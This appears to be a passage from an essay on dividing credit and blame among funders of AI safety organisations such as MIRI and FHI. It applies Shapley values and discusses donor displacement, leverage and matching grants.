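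The result also depends on which contributors the evaluator counts. FHI needed Bostrom as much as it needed Martin. Adding an indispensable director to the three-funder case raises the number of possible orders from six to 24. The founding donor's credit falls from 6.7 to 4.2, the director also gets 4.2, and each later donor's credit falls to 0.8. Adding researchers, administrators and the university would reduce the donors' shares further.

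The split also depends on how the evaluator groups the funders. Two essential funders get 5 each. But if one of them consists of a foundation that supplies the money and an office that chooses the grants, and the evaluator counts these separately, each of the three essential parties gets 3.3. The divided funder's total rises from 5 to 6.7, even though it has done nothing more. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy had roughly this arrangement.

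Other funders were not fully separate either. Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds) gave MIRI $100,000 in 2020 through its Long-Term Future Fund. EA Funds later explained that Open Philanthropy had supported it and that the two had historically shared staff. They began to separate in 2023, and two fund chairs at EA Funds who had joined Open Philanthropy's staff planned to step down.

Sempere works through a similar problem with made-up figures for a charity that reminds Indian parents to vaccinate their children. Each vaccination costs the charity $0.40 if he treats the government as one body, and $2.20 if he treats it as ten essential agencies. The charity still looks cheaper than the government, but the same change could easily reverse a comparison between two similar charities.

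Shapley values also require many more guesses than a counterfactual estimate, which only involves guessing what would have happened without the funder. With ten contributors, an evaluator has to estimate what each of 1,023 possible groups would have achieved, and nearly all of those groups never existed. For most of the grants in this history, nobody can confidently estimate even one such hypothetical outcome. The evidence can support little more than a rough division among three or four main contributors.

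### When a large funder displaces others

The analysis so far assumes that funders' choices are fixed, but a large grant can change what other donors do. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) uses "leverage" for a charity's influence on how others spend their money, and "funging" for cases where the charity's money replaces money that others would have given.

When a grant displaces another funder's money, that money can still do some good elsewhere. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) puts the chance that one of two large malaria funders would replace GiveWell's money at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. It estimates that the funder's next-best use of the money would be about 14% as valuable as the programme. By this reasoning, a dollar from GiveWell does about 83% of its apparent good in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. A staff member said the probabilities were subjective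 guesses.

GiveWell has sometimes been able to check whether other funders would step in. It looked at mosquito-net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not funded, and found that other funders had paid for some of them. AI funders could likewise check whether the applicants they rejected found funding elsewhere, and FLI could still do this for those it rejected in 2015.

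MIRI's fundraising looks more like displacement than any other case in AI safety. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports that its fundraisers raised $2.5 million in 2017, $947,000 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019, against a 2019 target of $1 million. Over the same period, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $6.4 million. Small donors may well have concluded that MIRI no longer needed their money.

But MIRI's list of possible reasons does not mention Open Philanthropy. It includes lower cryptocurrency prices, a change in American tax law and donors' unease about secret research. MIRI also noted that one to four large donors strongly affect each year's total, and that nobody gave more than $100,000 in 2019. One item on the list does suggest displacement, because it says MIRI's budget had grown so much that some donors might have thought further gifts would achieve less, and Open Philanthropy had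 paid for much of that growth. On the other hand, MIRI's best fundraiser came in the year of its first multi-year grant from Open Philanthropy. Displacement probably contributed to the decline, but there is no good way to say how much.

Recipients can also cause displacement by fundraising less. Andreoni and Payne, in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, studied more than 8,000 charities and found that government grants displaced private donations worth about 72% of the grant, mainly because the charities did less fundraising. According to *Government Grants Crowd Out Fund-Raising by Charities*, a 2011 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, for every $1,000 in grants a charity spent $141 less on fundraising and lost about $757 in donations as a result, although donors otherwise gave $41 more. Including the savings on fundraising, the charity was still about $425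 better off.

MIRI did much the same when large gifts let it go six years without a fundraiser. But MIRI is not a typical charity, so the 72% figure may not apply to it.

Ben Delo is a clearer case of a replaceable donor. He was to supply $1.46 million of MIRI's 2020 grant, according to MIRI, but the grant stayed the same size without him. His money would therefore have made no difference to MIRI, but it would have left Moskovitz and Tuna with $1.46 million more to spend on something else.

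Displacement also gives donors a reason to hide their plans. If two donors would each fill the same gap, each does better by waiting for the other. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver's dilemma”* (2014) describes a donor who planned to give $1 million to a deworming charity. GiveWell wanted the charity to raise $6.3 million, and the donor wanted more. The total would have stayed at $6.3 million if GiveWell had reduced its recommendation to allow for the gift, and reached $7.3 million if the donor had kept quiet. They settled on $6.8 million, halfway between the two. With two parties, the Shapley value also splits the gain from cooperation equally.

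### When a large funder draws others in

An endorsement can have the opposite effect. In an experiment reported in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* (Karlan and List, 2018), a charity raised more when it named the Gates Foundation as the source of a matching grant than when it kept the source anonymous. The effect was strongest among people who had already given to poverty charities that the foundation supported, which suggests that they trusted its judgment. According to J-PAL, a research centre that studies anti-poverty programmes, the matching offer raised the share of people who gave from 0.5% with no mention of a match to about 0.9%, but did not change the average gift.

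A grant can displace some private donations while attracting others. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* covers more than 13,000 Canadian charities, where grants reduced total private giving by nearly the value of the grants. Yet people gave more directly, rather than through events such as gala dinners. They may have taken the grant as a sign of quality, even as the charities held fewer dinners. In AI safety, Open Philanthropy's approval may have similarly encouraged donors who could not judge technical research themselves.

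Tallinn's $200,000 for Cambridge, which helped attract nearly $18 million, is probably the best example of leverage in this history. Each of the later grants plausibly needed Tallinn, the Cambridge academics and the foundation that paid for it. If the three share the credit equally, Tallinn gets credit for about $6 million, or 30 times what he gave.

Matching offers often attract less extra money than they appear to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match up to $1.6 million of donations to MIRI in 2025. MIRI raised $514,853 from other donors before 25 December and $1,287,584 from then on, as donors hurried to secure the full match. But many Americans give in the last week of the year anyway, for tax reasons, so the match can't account for all the late giving.

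Facebook's 2019 match did more to redistribute money among charities than to increase the total. Facebook offered $7 million to charities in general, and donors used it up within 14 seconds. MIRI reports that its supporters were quick enough to get $45,915 of it, but another charity would presumably have received that money otherwise.

Early donors can lose this kind of influence by stopping too soon. In *GiveWell*, an essay about GiveWell and its largest donor, Hoffman distinguishes people who stop giving after a big funder arrives from those who stop because they expect one. He thinks stopping in advance is nearly always a mistake, because early money attracts later funders. FHI's history supports him, since its funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*, which Martin's money had helped pay for.

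### Should blame follow the same rule?

Sempere applies the Shapley value to blame as well as credit. In his example, ten people each copy and release GPT-2, and the first release does all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so nobody is to blame under a counterfactual analysis. Under the Shapley value, each is responsible for a tenth of the harm. OpenAI's early backers could make the same excuse by pointing to other potential funders. A funder that claims a share of the credit for joint successes should also accept a share of the blame for joint failures, calculated the same way.

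However, the rule measures how much each party contributed, which is only part of blame. If a hundred people had released the model, each person's share would fall to a hundredth, even though each had done the same thing. It is hard to believe that recruiting 90 more people makes the first ten less guilty. The rule also treats a donor who ignored clear warnings the same as one whom the recipient deceived. Dividing the harm by Shapley values makes sense, but judging how badly a funder behaved requires separately examining what it knew.

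Dividing credit is also difficult when one grant repairs the damage from another. Suppose a grant to an AI company does harm worth 10, and a different donor's safety research undoes all of it. If the harmful grant joins first, it subtracts 10 and the research adds 10. If the research joins first, neither changes anything. Averaging over the two orders gives −5 for the harmful grant and +5 for the research. The donor who funded the harmful grant therefore gets only half the blame, and would have got none by paying for both, because the two scores cancel. Open Philanthropy funded both OpenAI and a good deal of safety research, but nobody knows how much harm the OpenAI grant did or how much of it the research could undo.

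A funder that wants to make amends for harm should be especially careful not to overestimate its own credit. A commenter on *Offsetting is more expensive than it's assumed* argues that estimates good enough for choosing a charity may be too generous for this purpose, because they give the donor nearly all the credit. People also tend to forget other contributors, so even the lower of the counterfactual and Shapley figures may be too high. If a funder did harm worth 10 and shares the credit for its later grants equally with two other essential parties, those grants must achieve 30 to make up for the harm.
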